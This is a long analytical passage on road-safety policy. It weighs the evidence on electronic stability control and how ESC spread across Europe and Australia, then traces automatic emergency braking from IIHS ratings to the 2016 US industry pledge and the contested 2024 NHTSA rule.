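The most thorough criticism of these studies comes from af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*. They combined 23 studies from several countries and argued that the usual methods exaggerate the benefit in four ways:

- Careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with ESC, so some of the difference in crashes would come from the drivers.
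- Drivers may take more risks once they trust the system, as some studies found with antilock brakes.
- If cars with ESC have more control crashes, perhaps because their drivers brake later, the odds ratio falls even when the number of skids does not.
- A large percentage of a narrow category can be a small percentage of all crashes. In a Canadian study, ESC prevented 41 per cent of the crashes that the researchers considered relevant but only about 10 per cent of all crashes.

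The last point is correct, but NHTSA avoids the problem in its accounting by applying each percentage only to the matching type of crash. The evidence for the other three is weak. The meta-analysis found large average reductions, of 48 per cent in fatal single-vehicle crashes and 63 per cent in fatal rollovers, which agreed with earlier reviews. If careful buyers had inflated the early results, the effect should have shrunk as ESC became common, but af Wåhlberg and Dorn found only very weak support for this. Differences between buyers should also have produced larger effects in studies that compared different models than in those that compared versions of the same model, but the effects were smaller.

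The design of the American studies also limits the problem. When ESC goes from unavailable to standard on a model, buyers of that model cannot choose whether to have it. In the Iowa simulator, the researchers decided which drivers had ESC, and ESC still prevented most losses of control. However, the simulator could not show whether drivers would become careless after years with ESC.

The results in the meta-analysis vary far more than chance can explain, so a single figure for the effect of ESC is less certain than it looks. Many studies also left out the sample sizes needed to find out why they differ.

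A companion study of national trends challenges the earlier estimates more strongly. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2023) used American data from 1991 to 2021 to test whether deaths had fallen as much as those estimates implied. Fatal crashes of the relevant types were already declining before ESC arrived, and declined more slowly afterwards. The study found that the effect on rollovers was at most two thirds of the earlier estimates, and found no effect on single-vehicle crashes.

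NHTSA also reported in a research note that the share of road deaths in rollovers stayed roughly constant from 2001 to 2012, although it had been expected to fall. But only about 17 per cent of American vehicles had ESC in 2010, so even if ESC prevented 70 per cent of rollovers in those vehicles, it would have cut all rollovers by only about 12 per cent. ESC also prevents other road deaths, which lowers total deaths and makes a fall in the rollover share harder to see.

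This explanation does not work for the later years, since NHTSA estimates that 46.5 per cent of registered vehicles had ESC by 2014. However, national trends also reflect other changes on American roads, including the surge in deaths during the pandemic. The trend study included controls for some of these factors, but unlike the earlier studies, it could not compare otherwise similar vehicles with and without ESC.

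*Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025), NHTSA's newest evaluation, studied 136 models that switched to standard ESC, using police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015. The risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover was 47.7 per cent lower with ESC, after adjustment for vehicle type and speed. This is smaller than the 65 and 69 per cent reductions that NHTSA reported in 2011, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. The adjustment for speed also means the estimate would miss any harm from drivers going faster because they had ESC.

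The evidence still supports a substantial benefit from ESC, though probably a smaller one than NHTSA assumed in 2007, at least for rollovers. A smaller benefit would lower the estimates of lives saved by the rule and by voluntary adoption in roughly the same proportion. The rule's share would stay at a little over a quarter, because it depends mostly on how many vehicles would have had ESC without the rule.

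## Electronic stability control in Europe and Australia

Nearly all new cars in Sweden had ESC before any law or star rating required it. When a campaign for ESC began there in mid-2003, about 15 per cent of new cars had it. Four years later the share was over 90 per cent, and by late 2008 it was about 98 per cent. Euro NCAP first made ESC a condition for five stars in February 2009. The EU required it on new models from November 2011 and on every new car from November 2014, according to SWOV's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC)*.

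| Date | Event | New cars with ESC |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2003 | Swedish campaign begins | Sweden, about 15% |
| 2003 | Danish tax deduction begins | Denmark, 30% |
| Mid-2007 | | Sweden, over 90% |
| January 2008 | Australian programme requires ESC for five stars | |
| 2008 | | Denmark, 90%; Sweden, about 98% |
| February 2009 | First Euro NCAP results that require ESC for five stars | |
| March 2009 | European Parliament votes for a mandate | |
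| November 2011 | EU mandate covers new models | |
| November 2014 | EU mandate covers all new cars | |

The five-star condition therefore came too late to cause the Swedish increase. Euro NCAP's stars did contribute indirectly, because Swedish fleet buyers required both five stars and ESC in their purchasing rules.

### How Swedish buyers combined stars with ESC

Evidence for the campaign came from a 2003 Swedish study, cited by the European Commission, in which cars with ESC were 22 per cent less likely to crash than cars without it. The reductions were larger on wet roads (32 per cent) and snowy roads (38 per cent). The Swedish authorities advised people to buy cars with ESC but did not require them to. The Australian government's *Regulation Impact Statement for the Control of Vehicle Stability* (2009) reported that this promotion won public support, and that carmakers then began to include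 the system.

Private buyers found ESC hard to judge, but a fleet manager only had to add it to a list of requirements. The Swedish Road Administration did this in its travel policy, which, according to ETSC, required short-term rental cars to have five stars, ESC and a seat belt reminder for the driver. The administration had to list ESC separately because the occupant ratings of that period did not cover it, so a five-star car could lack it. For crash safety, purchasing staff could copy a star threshold into a contract without understanding the tests. Tingvall had roles at both the road administration and Euro NCAP, which may help explain why the rules relied on the stars.

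The insurer Folksam used a similar combination in its November 2007 report advising car buyers, which covered 172 models. To be listed as safe, a car needed ESC, approved whiplash protection, and either a good record in real crashes or five Euro NCAP stars. When Folksam (2008) ranked organisations by the cars they bought, it used the stars only for models that its own crash study had not covered. A model in that study had to be at least 30 per cent safer than the average car, regardless of its star rating.

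Folksam applied the same criteria to the cars that organisations bought in 2005 and in 2007. It left out rental firms and the car trade. The table gives the share of cars that met the safety criteria, which included ESC:

| Buyer | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies | 78% | 91% |
| County councils | 71% | 81% |
| Municipalities | 51% | 64% |
| Companies | 67% | 68% |
| All of these | 66% | 69% |

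The criteria required ESC, so at least 66 per cent of the cars that these organisations bought in 2005 must have had it. Only about 15 per cent of all new Swedish cars had ESC two years earlier. Organisations had taken up ESC early in the campaign, but Folksam gives no matching figure for private buyers, so it is uncertain whether fleets led the market or kept pace with it. The share of companies' cars that met the criteria hardly rose after 2005, probably because most of the cars that failed already had ESC but lacked something else, such as whiplash protection.

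The road administration ranked first among the state agencies. Of the 196 cars it bought in 2007, 98 per cent met Folksam's criteria for both safety and fuel consumption. Eighty-two municipalities bought no car that met both.

Those 196 cars were less than a thousandth of the roughly 300,000 new cars that Swedes bought that year, so the administration's own purchases cannot have had much effect on the market. Its rules mattered because larger buyers copied them. Organisations bought half of Sweden's new cars, including more than 67,000 bought by rental firms and the car trade. Hertz, Avis and Europcar set out to upgrade their whole fleets so that every customer could have a car that met the administration's rules. Buying one kind of car is simpler for a rental firm than keeping a separate stock for officials, so one customer's rule can affect the cars offered to everyone. However, ETSC described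 this upgrade as still under way in April 2009, when nearly every new car already had ESC. The rental firms may therefore have contributed less to the early increase than the organisations in Folksam's table.

Swedish fitment of ESC rose by more than 75 percentage points in four years. A model typically stays on sale for about five, so this speed suggests that manufacturers added ESC to their Swedish cars without waiting to redesign them. Manufacturers often made ESC standard on a car in one country and optional or unavailable on the same car in another. An importer who thought buyers wanted ESC could order it for every car if the factory already offered it.

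### Finland's winters, Denmark's tax and the Dutch base model

Swedish winters are another possible reason for the high demand. Lie (2012), in *Managing Traffic Safety*, estimated that ESC roughly halved serious and fatal loss-of-control crashes on wet, icy or snow-covered roads. But winters are at least as hard in Finland, where ESC spread at a much steadier pace.

Luoma and Peltola (2016), in *Ajonvakautusjärjestelmän yleistyminen Suomessa*, a study for the Finnish transport safety agency, found that the share of new cars with ESC as standard had risen in a roughly straight line since 1998 and had recently reached 100 per cent. They do not say which year it reached 100 per cent, but this hardly affects the comparison with Sweden. If the share rose steadily from zero in 1998 to 100 per cent in some year between 2010 and 2014, it was 31 to 42 per cent in 2003 and 63 to 83 per cent in 2008.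 Finland would then have been ahead of Sweden when the Swedish campaign began and behind it five years later, as one would expect if the campaign worked.

The Finnish figures are approximate. Finland had no usable register of ESC, so Luoma and Peltola asked importers when each model had first carried it as standard equipment. Importers answered for only ten makes. To cover three quarters of the cars on the road in 2014, they filled the gaps from sources that included Euro NCAP's results, old brochures and two car websites whose entries nobody systematically checks. They also did not count ESC bought as an optional extra, so the figures understate how many Finnish cars had it, particularly in the early years. This undercount strengthens the conclusion that Finland started ahead of Sweden but weakens the conclusion that it later fell behind.

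Denmark made ESC cheaper instead of putting it into purchasing rules. Its car registration tax is among the highest in Europe and is based on the car's price, so it also raises the cost of extra equipment. At a tax rate of 100 per cent, for example, a €400 system would add €800 to the price. Denmark already exempted airbags and antilock brakes, and in 2003 it introduced a deduction for ESC. Fitment rose from 30 per cent that year to 90 per cent in 2008, by which time Denmark had the highest proportion of cars with ESC as standard in Europe.

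Jesper Solund of the Danish Road Safety Council told ETSC that he was convinced the tax system had strongly influenced buyers. The timing supports this view, and Denmark's winters are mild, so weather is an unlikely explanation. But ETSC gives no fitment rates from before 2003, so its figures cannot show whether growth accelerated when the deduction began. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, as it did in Finland.

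In the Netherlands, SWOV reports that ESC was standard on the base versions of only 17.5 per cent of the fifty best-selling models in 2008, up from less than 2 per cent ten years earlier. This figure understates how many Dutch buyers got ESC, because some paid extra for it or chose a more expensive version. Even so, Dutch buyers were much more likely than Danish buyers to find a car without it. SWOV also notes that Dutch roads are relatively safe, so ESC may prevent fewer deaths there than in other countries. This may have made promoting it less urgent.

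Euro NCAP's stars cannot explain these differences, because buyers throughout Europe could look up the same rating for a given car. The European average for ESC fitment was only about 50 per cent in 2007–08, whereas fitment should have risen everywhere if manufacturers had been fitting ESC because they expected Euro NCAP to require it eventually. Denmark led in standard ESC in 2008 but was not among the three countries with the most five-star cars.

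Buyers and governments used the star ratings differently from country to country. Swedish officials could ask for ESC in purchasing contracts that already had a five-star rule. The ratings can explain part of Sweden's lead in that limited sense, but they have little to do with Denmark's.

### What the five-star condition changed in 2009

Euro NCAP made ESC a condition of five stars when it introduced its single overall rating. What Car?'s *Euro NCAP demands stability control* reported that most versions of a model had to have ESC, and Van Ratingen of Euro NCAP told ETSC that this meant fitting it as standard on the majority of versions sold. A manufacturer could therefore leave ESC off some of the cheaper versions and still earn five stars.

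The Mitsubishi Lancer and the Subaru Impreza were among the first cars Euro NCAP rated under the new system, and in some countries both were still sold in versions without ESC. Mitsubishi and Subaru promised to change this almost immediately after the assessment.

These promises are the most direct evidence that the condition affected the equipment of particular cars. Both companies already fitted ESC to some versions of these cars, so the condition could make a difference by closing the remaining gaps between versions and between countries. A purchasing rule in Stockholm could not affect a Lancer sold in another country, but a star rating that applied across Europe could. Ratings may therefore explain why low-fitment countries began to catch up after 2009, though not why Sweden and Denmark were so far ahead before then.

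Between 2007 and 2012, Euro NCAP also gradually moved from testing the best-selling version of each model to testing the version with the least safety equipment. Van Ratingen hoped this would encourage manufacturers to make equipment standard throughout the EU, including in central and eastern Europe, where buyers more often chose the basic versions.

The condition did not affect older ratings. Carsales' *Euro NCAP follows Aussie lead* (2008) noted that a car with five stars from the last tests of 2008 might not have earned them a few months later. Retesting every such car would have been too expensive, so manufacturers could keep advertising the old stars even for cars without ESC.

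A larger difficulty in measuring the condition's effect is that the mandate followed it so closely. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2008, and Parliament voted for it a month after the first results under the new condition. A manufacturer that launched a model in 2009 and expected to sell it for more than five years had to plan for ESC anyway, but the condition gave it a reason to make ESC standard immediately instead of waiting until 2014. In Finland, ESC adoption grew steadily from 1998, with no obvious jump in 2009. ESC may already have been too common there for the condition to matter much, and the effect could have been larger in countries where adoption was lower.

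Euro NCAP also promoted ESC outside its star ratings. It published figures on how widely manufacturers fitted ESC and, with the European Commission, supported a public information campaign called "Choose ESC".

### Australia's earlier condition

ANCAP, the Australian rating programme, acted a year before Euro NCAP. From the start of 2008 it refused five stars to any car it tested that did not have ESC. Fitment was already rising fast, according to the figures that the Department of Infrastructure collected:

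| Period | New cars and SUVs with ESC |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 5% |
| 2004 | 10% |
| 2006 | 15% |
| 2007 | 25% |
| October 2007 | 48% |
| April to June 2008 | 60% |

The two figures for 2007 are hard to reconcile, and they lead to different conclusions about ANCAP's condition. Measured from 25 per cent, fitment more than doubled within about a year, and the condition looks remarkably effective. Measured from 48 per cent, fitment rose by 12 percentage points in about seven months, no faster than it must have been growing before.

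The higher figure is more credible. The lower one belongs to a series based partly on sales data from 2000 to 2005, so its 2007 entry was probably a projection. The October figure is more specific, with separate rates of 43.7 per cent for cars and 61.7 per cent for SUVs. Most of the growth up to mid-2008 therefore came before the condition took effect, though manufacturers may have known about it in advance.

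Manufacturers could not add ESC to some cars quickly in response to a new rating. Toyota had settled the specification of the 2008 Corolla in 2005 without considering ESC, so Australia's best-selling car still lacked it in early 2008. Other models already had ESC, but only on some versions. Subaru offered it only as an option on one expensive version of the Forester, and not at all on the other four. Toyota made it standard on two of the Prado's eight versions. The department estimated that making ESC standard on these popular models would have raised the share of new vehicles with standard ESC in January 2008 from 41 to 54 per cent. Requiring ESC for a five-star rating could spread it fairly quickly across models like the Forester and the Prado, because their manufacturers had already adapted it to them.

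Australia's ESC fitment rate was 60 per cent in 2008, above the latest figures for Europe (50 per cent) and the United States (46 per cent). Supply does not easily explain this lead, because about 60 per cent of Australia's imported passenger vehicles came from Japan and Korea, where only a quarter of new cars had ESC. ANCAP's condition may have contributed to the lead in 2008, but Australia was already close to the European level in October 2007. Governments and manufacturers had been promoting ESC since 2006, and Mitsubishi had run an advertising campaign solely about ESC.

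Fleets bought about half of Australia's new cars, as in Sweden, and the carmaker Holden let fleet buyers set the specifications of its fleet models. But Australia's public purchasing rules arrived later than Sweden's and were weaker at first. The federal government required its agencies only to consider ESC. Victoria and Queensland had announced programmes that would make ESC compulsory for their fleets, and Western Australia was still developing a policy.

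The department calculated that a stricter fleet policy would save only 11 lives over thirty years and that its costs would exceed its benefits. This estimate is weak evidence about whether the Swedish approach worked, because most popular models already offered ESC by 2008. The department assumed that nearly all new cars would soon have it, so a fleet policy could only bring some purchases forward. When Sweden began, six out of seven new cars lacked ESC, so a fleet rule could affect far more purchases.

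The department recommended a national mandate that would cover new models from 1 November 2011 and all new cars and SUVs from 1 November 2013. Some state governments wanted an earlier timetable, closer to the American one. The department refused because ESC had spread so fast that suppliers were short of engineers and production capacity. Australia bought about 1 per cent of the world's cars, so it also risked losing models if it set its own dates. The department left out light commercial vehicles after the industry listed about 15 models that it would have to withdraw.

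The number of lives the mandate would save depended almost entirely on how many vehicles manufacturers would fit with ESC without it. Manufacturers expected to fit ESC to 90 per cent of cars and 95 per cent of SUVs by 2012, and to 95 per cent of both by 2014. The mandate would save 128 lives over thirty years if fitment then stayed at 95 per cent, but only about 15 if fitment reached 100 per cent by 2015–16 without a law. Even the 95 per cent was not purely voluntary, since the department thought that manufacturers around the world were adopting ESC partly because they expected most governments to require it.

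## Automatic emergency braking, from ratings to a pledge to a rule

American regulators mandated ESC while most new cars still lacked it. They took longer to mandate automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision. In 2016 NHTSA and IIHS negotiated a voluntary commitment with 20 manufacturers, and the next year NHTSA refused a petition for a rule. By August 2023 all 20 had AEB on at least 95 per cent of their light vehicles. NHTSA issued a mandate much stricter than the commitment in 2024. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, and NHTSA now proposes extending the deadline to 2031.

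### How AEB works and how IIHS graded it

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to track the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If a collision looks imminent, the system warns the driver. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it adds braking force.

IIHS (2013) began rating these systems partly to encourage manufacturers to adopt them faster. Each car approached a target at 12 mph and again at 25 mph, and earned points for the speed it lost before reaching the target. IIHS's *Status Report* (2014) gives the scale:

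| Speed reduction | Points at 12 mph | Points at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mph | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 mph | 1 | 1 |
| 10 to 21 mph | 2 | 2 |
| 22 mph or more | | 3 |

A warning that met NHTSA's criteria added one point. A system with one point in total was rated basic, two to four points made it advanced, and five or six made it superior. A car that gave a qualifying warning, stopped completely in the 12 mph test and slowed by 8 mph in the 25 mph test would score four points and be rated advanced.

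In the first round, 7 of 74 vehicles were rated superior and 6 advanced, according to Green Car Reports' *IIHS Unveils First Frontal Crash Protection Ratings*. Eight months later, 21 of 24 newly rated models were advanced or better. Many of those were luxury cars, so the two rounds are not directly comparable, but some manufacturers had clearly improved their systems. BMW's earlier system braked for a stopped car only if the sensors had first detected that car moving. Its new system didn't have this limitation, and the 3 series' rating rose from basic to advanced.

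IIHS rated AEB even when buyers had to pay extra for it, so a manufacturer could earn a superior rating without making the system standard. More than 20 per cent of 2014 models offered AEB, twice as many as in 2012, but mostly as an option. The ratings may have helped to make AEB available. In early 2016, two and a half years after they began, none of the 30 best-selling models in the United States had it as standard equipment, according to the Cars.com article *Automakers, Safety Officials Make Crash Avoidance Systems Standard by 2022*.

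Euro NCAP began testing AEB in 2014 and added pedestrian tests in 2015 and cyclist tests in 2018, according to The AA. Euro NCAP's first tests used a dummy car and approach speeds of up to 80 km/h (50 mph), twice the top speed of the IIHS test.

### What the manufacturers promised

Ten manufacturers made the commitment in September 2015 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. DOT and IIHS Announce Historic Commitment from 10 Automakers*, 2015). By March 2016, 20 had joined, accounting for more than 99 per cent of the American market (IIHS, 2016). Like the 2003 commitment on side impacts, this one took its threshold from IIHS tests. The brakes had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approached at 25 mph and hit the target at 15 mph would pass with 36 per cent of its original kinetic energy left.

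The companies promised AEB on "virtually all" vehicles, in practice 95 per cent, weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded by the production year that began in September 2022. Cars with manual gearboxes had two more years, and heavier vehicles, up to 10,000 pounds, had three. The commitment set no interim targets or penalties.

The pledge did require publicity. NHTSA put the signed letters in a public docket, and *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (Beuse, 2016) lists them. Each company then reported the share of its vehicles fitted with the technology every year until it reached the target, and the magazine *Consumer Reports* helped monitor progress.

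### Who fitted AEB, and when

The table gives the percentage of each manufacturer's light vehicles that met the commitment. Each production year ends in August. Some later figures exclude vehicles with manual gearboxes or repeat an earlier report, and "95+" means only that the company had passed the target.

| Manufacturer | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
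| Tesla | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BMW | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
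| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
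| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

The median manufacturer's share of vehicles with automatic emergency braking rose from 27 per cent in 2017 to 53, 82 and 95 per cent in the next three years. Half of the companies were at or near the target two years early, when the deadline put little pressure on them. Competition, cheaper sensors and the IIHS awards, which required an advanced system for Top Safety Pick+ from 2015, could all help explain this early progress.

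The slowest companies are better evidence that the commitment mattered. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche were between 70 and 75 per cent in 2022, and all four reached at least 96 per cent in the final year allowed. Falling costs would not have brought four different companies to the target in the same year. General Motors alone made 2.8 million vehicles in 2017, according to NHTSA, so its late increase put AEB into many cars.

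Public criticism seems to have had less effect than the deadline. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), David Friedman of *Consumer Reports* named General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover as companies that were letting their customers down, and warned that further delay would show the need for a mandate. A year later Fiat Chrysler had gone from 10 to 14 per cent. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that its big increase, from 43 to 96 per cent, came in 2022. Jaguar Land Rover's zeros are misleading because the company had AEB as standard on most of its 2020 models but had not reported that the systems met the agreed threshold.

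The averaging rule let a company count heavy pickups and vans together with its lighter vehicles, so one that sold mostly cars and SUVs could reach 95 per cent overall while leaving most of its heavy models without AEB. By 2023 General Motors had met the target for its whole range with AEB on only 6 per cent of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Ford had it on 78 per cent of its vehicles in that weight range. On 2 December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that Stellantis had become the last company to comply. Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had equipped all their heavy vehicles, although the commitment did not require it.

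### How much time the commitment saved

NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the commitment would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule, because the agency could not realistically have a requirement in force before 2025. IIHS calculated that the earlier adoption would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. It later raised those figures to 42,000 and 20,000, based on research showing that AEB with a warning halved rear-end crashes.

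The commitment was six years ahead of the rule NHTSA eventually wrote, and the gap will be eight years if the proposed delay goes through. But the two cover different equipment. The commitment produced systems that slow a car in city traffic, while the rule requires systems that avoid collisions on fast roads and at night. The commitment may also be the reason the rule came so late.

### The safety groups' objections

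In January 2016, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, petitioned the agency to require warnings and automatic braking on all light vehicles. Ten companies had signed the pledge by then, and ten more signed later. The Center for Auto Safety pressed NHTSA about the petition in May (Center for Auto Safety, 2016), and the petitioners later sued the agency for not answering. "Voluntary standards don't work," Claybrook said in Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*, adding that they protected manufacturers rather than consumers. Consumer Watchdog also complained that the agreement let companies choose whether to install AEB at all.

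The critics were wrong about fitment. Every company that signed met the target, even though there was no legal penalty for missing it. The critics had a stronger case on performance. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage occur at speeds above 25 mph, the fastest speed in the tests behind the commitment. Only 1 per cent of the light vehicles that struck another vehicle from behind in fatal crashes in 2019 were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, and 38 per cent were on roads with a limit of at least 65 mph.

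The commitment also left out pedestrians. Frontal impacts from light vehicles killed 4,069 pedestrians in 2019, more than twice the number of people who died in rear-end crashes involving those vehicles. About three quarters of all pedestrian deaths happened in the dark.

IIHS and NHTSA replied that a low threshold would not hold back better systems, and they were largely right. By late 2022 most manufacturers' standard systems earned a superior rating, and many could detect pedestrians. In Euro NCAP's early years, by contrast, companies left the fronts of their cars hard for a decade. Pedestrian detection probably spread more easily because it can use the same sensors and brakes as the rest of AEB, whereas a softer bonnet requires redesigning the car.

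But IIHS research also found that most of these systems worked poorly in the dark. A buyer could not assume that a car with AEB would stop for someone crossing the road at night, and the commitment did not require it to.

### What the 2024 rule demands

In the infrastructure act of November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require AEB. NHTSA proposed a rule in June 2023 and issued it in the spring of 2024 as FMVSS 127. It covers every new light vehicle up to 10,000 pounds, without the pledge's 5 per cent allowance.

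| | 2016 commitment | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Lose 10 mph in a 12 or 25 mph test, or 5 mph in both | No contact at up to 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver also brakes |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | No contact in tests in daylight and darkness |
| Top speed at which the system must work | Not specified | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Deadline for large manufacturers | September 2022 to September 2025, depending on the vehicle | September 2029 |

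Avoiding contact at high speed is much harder than slowing down at low speed, because braking distance rises with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 0.9 g, a car needs about 7 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 44 metres from 62 mph. The system therefore has to recognise the danger from further away, when it has less information and the driver may still be about to steer round the obstacle. Waiting leads to a collision with the car ahead, but acting too early makes the car brake hard unnecessarily, so the rule includes tests for false braking. It also bans any switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, with an exception for law enforcement.

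NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. That is a little over $20 a vehicle, with 15 to 16 million vehicles sold a year. The estimate is low because NHTSA assumed that nearly all cars would already have the hardware. Most would need only better software, and 5 per cent would also need a radar as a second sensor. The commitment helped make the hardware common by bringing AEB to about 90 per cent of vehicles built in 2022.

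Another reason NHTSA gave for not leaving the matter to ratings was that only about 70 per cent of vehicles had ESC or rear-view cameras while its ratings covered them. The ESC example is weak because the ESC mandate was already phasing in by then. A better argument is that, under the commitment, about 90 per cent of 2022 vehicles had some form of AEB but only about 65 per cent passed the AEB tests in the government's ratings.

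### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and the small manufacturer Glickenhaus asked for changes to the rule, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In November 2024 NHTSA granted parts of their petitions but left the main requirements unchanged. John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, had called the 62 mph requirement "practically impossible", according to Noble's *Auto lobby sues Biden administration over automatic emergency braking rule*. He also predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive.

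On 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump returned to office, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the Alliance praised AEB itself as "game-changing" and recalled the voluntary commitment. Consumer Reports, which had helped to monitor that commitment, called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*.

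The court has not ruled. In February 2025 it agreed to suspend the case while the new administration reviewed the rule, and it was still suspended in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline to September 2031 for large manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the rule is practicable and how often AEB brakes without cause. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA completes the change.

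NHTSA's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024 the agency had pointed to tests in which many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided both cars and pedestrian dummies, even at speeds above those used in its ratings. Both findings can be true, because a mandate requires every model to pass every scenario. But NHTSA didn't say in the announcement how many 2025 models failed, or by how much, so it is hard to judge whether they need two more years.

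Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) objects that manufacturers already had more than five years to comply, and that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of AEB. The second point is weak because most of those systems were not designed to meet this rule.

### Harder tests from IIHS

While the rule has been in dispute, IIHS has made its own tests harder. Its original test no longer separated good systems from average ones, so IIHS dropped it from the award criteria for 2023. It also added a night-time pedestrian test to that year's requirements for Top Safety Pick+. In 2024 it introduced a higher-speed test with a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets, as well as a car.

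IIHS says that manufacturers have "responded to the challenge" and that current systems typically detect pedestrians, which it attributes partly to the pedestrian test it launched in 2019. Its December 2026 announcement includes no scores to show how fast the systems improved. NHTSA's preliminary results for 2025 models suggest that high speeds and darkness are still difficult, at least at the level the rule requires. In the original test, 13 of 74 vehicles were rated advanced or better at first, and about nine years later most standard systems were rated superior. The new tests have been running for only two or three years.

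### Whether the commitment delayed the law

The best evidence that it did is NHTSA's explanation for rejecting the safety groups' petition, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017). According to the official summary in Justia's *Department of Transportation January 25, 2017* (2017), the agency had already taken significant steps to encourage AEB in a way that left room for innovation. Congress ordered a rule nearly five years later, and the 2029 deadline falls seven years and ten months after that order. If NHTSA had started in January 2017 and worked at the same pace, its rule would have taken effect in late 2024, close to its forecast of 2025.

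That calculation probably overstates the harm done by the commitment. A rule written in 2017 would have been weaker, because few cars could then avoid a collision at 50 mph or detect a pedestrian in the dark. It also might not have been finished, since the administration that took office that January did not even carry out the planned upgrade of the ratings. A commitment does not always prevent regulation, either. NHTSA proposed its side-impact rule five months after manufacturers signed the 2003 commitment.

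The European Union mandated AEB earlier than the United States but set a less demanding standard. Its 2019 General Safety Regulation required new models from July 2022, and all new cars from July 2024, to have AEB that detects vehicles ahead. The requirement to detect pedestrians and cyclists followed two years later in each case, reaching all new cars in July 2026. The technical standard requires the system to work only up to 60 km/h (37 mph), compared with 90 mph under the American rule.

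American manufacturers' voluntary deadline for most light vehicles came a little before the EU's deadline for all new cars, so the commitment did about as well as a law on basic AEB. The EU is at least three years ahead on pedestrian detection, and five if NHTSA adopts its proposed delay. A modest American rule on pedestrian detection could probably have taken effect by now, with the 62 mph requirement to follow. NHTSA had proposed phasing in some of the pedestrian tests, but dropped the phase-in when it gave manufacturers until 2029 to meet all the requirements at once.

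## Ratings where safety law is weak: Latin America and India

The American and European ratings compared cars that had already met a legal minimum. In most of Latin America in 2010, and in India as late as 2014, no law required a new car to pass the United Nations' basic frontal crash test. A car that rated badly in these markets might therefore have been illegal to sell in Europe.

### The first Latin American results

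Latin NCAP, a programme backed by motoring organisations, consumer groups and the Inter-American Development Bank, published its first results on 18 October 2010, according to RoadSafe's *Latin NCAP joins worldwide NCAP consumer testing* (2010). It used Euro NCAP's offset frontal test at 64 km/h, which involves about 31 per cent more energy than the similar UN test at 56 km/h.

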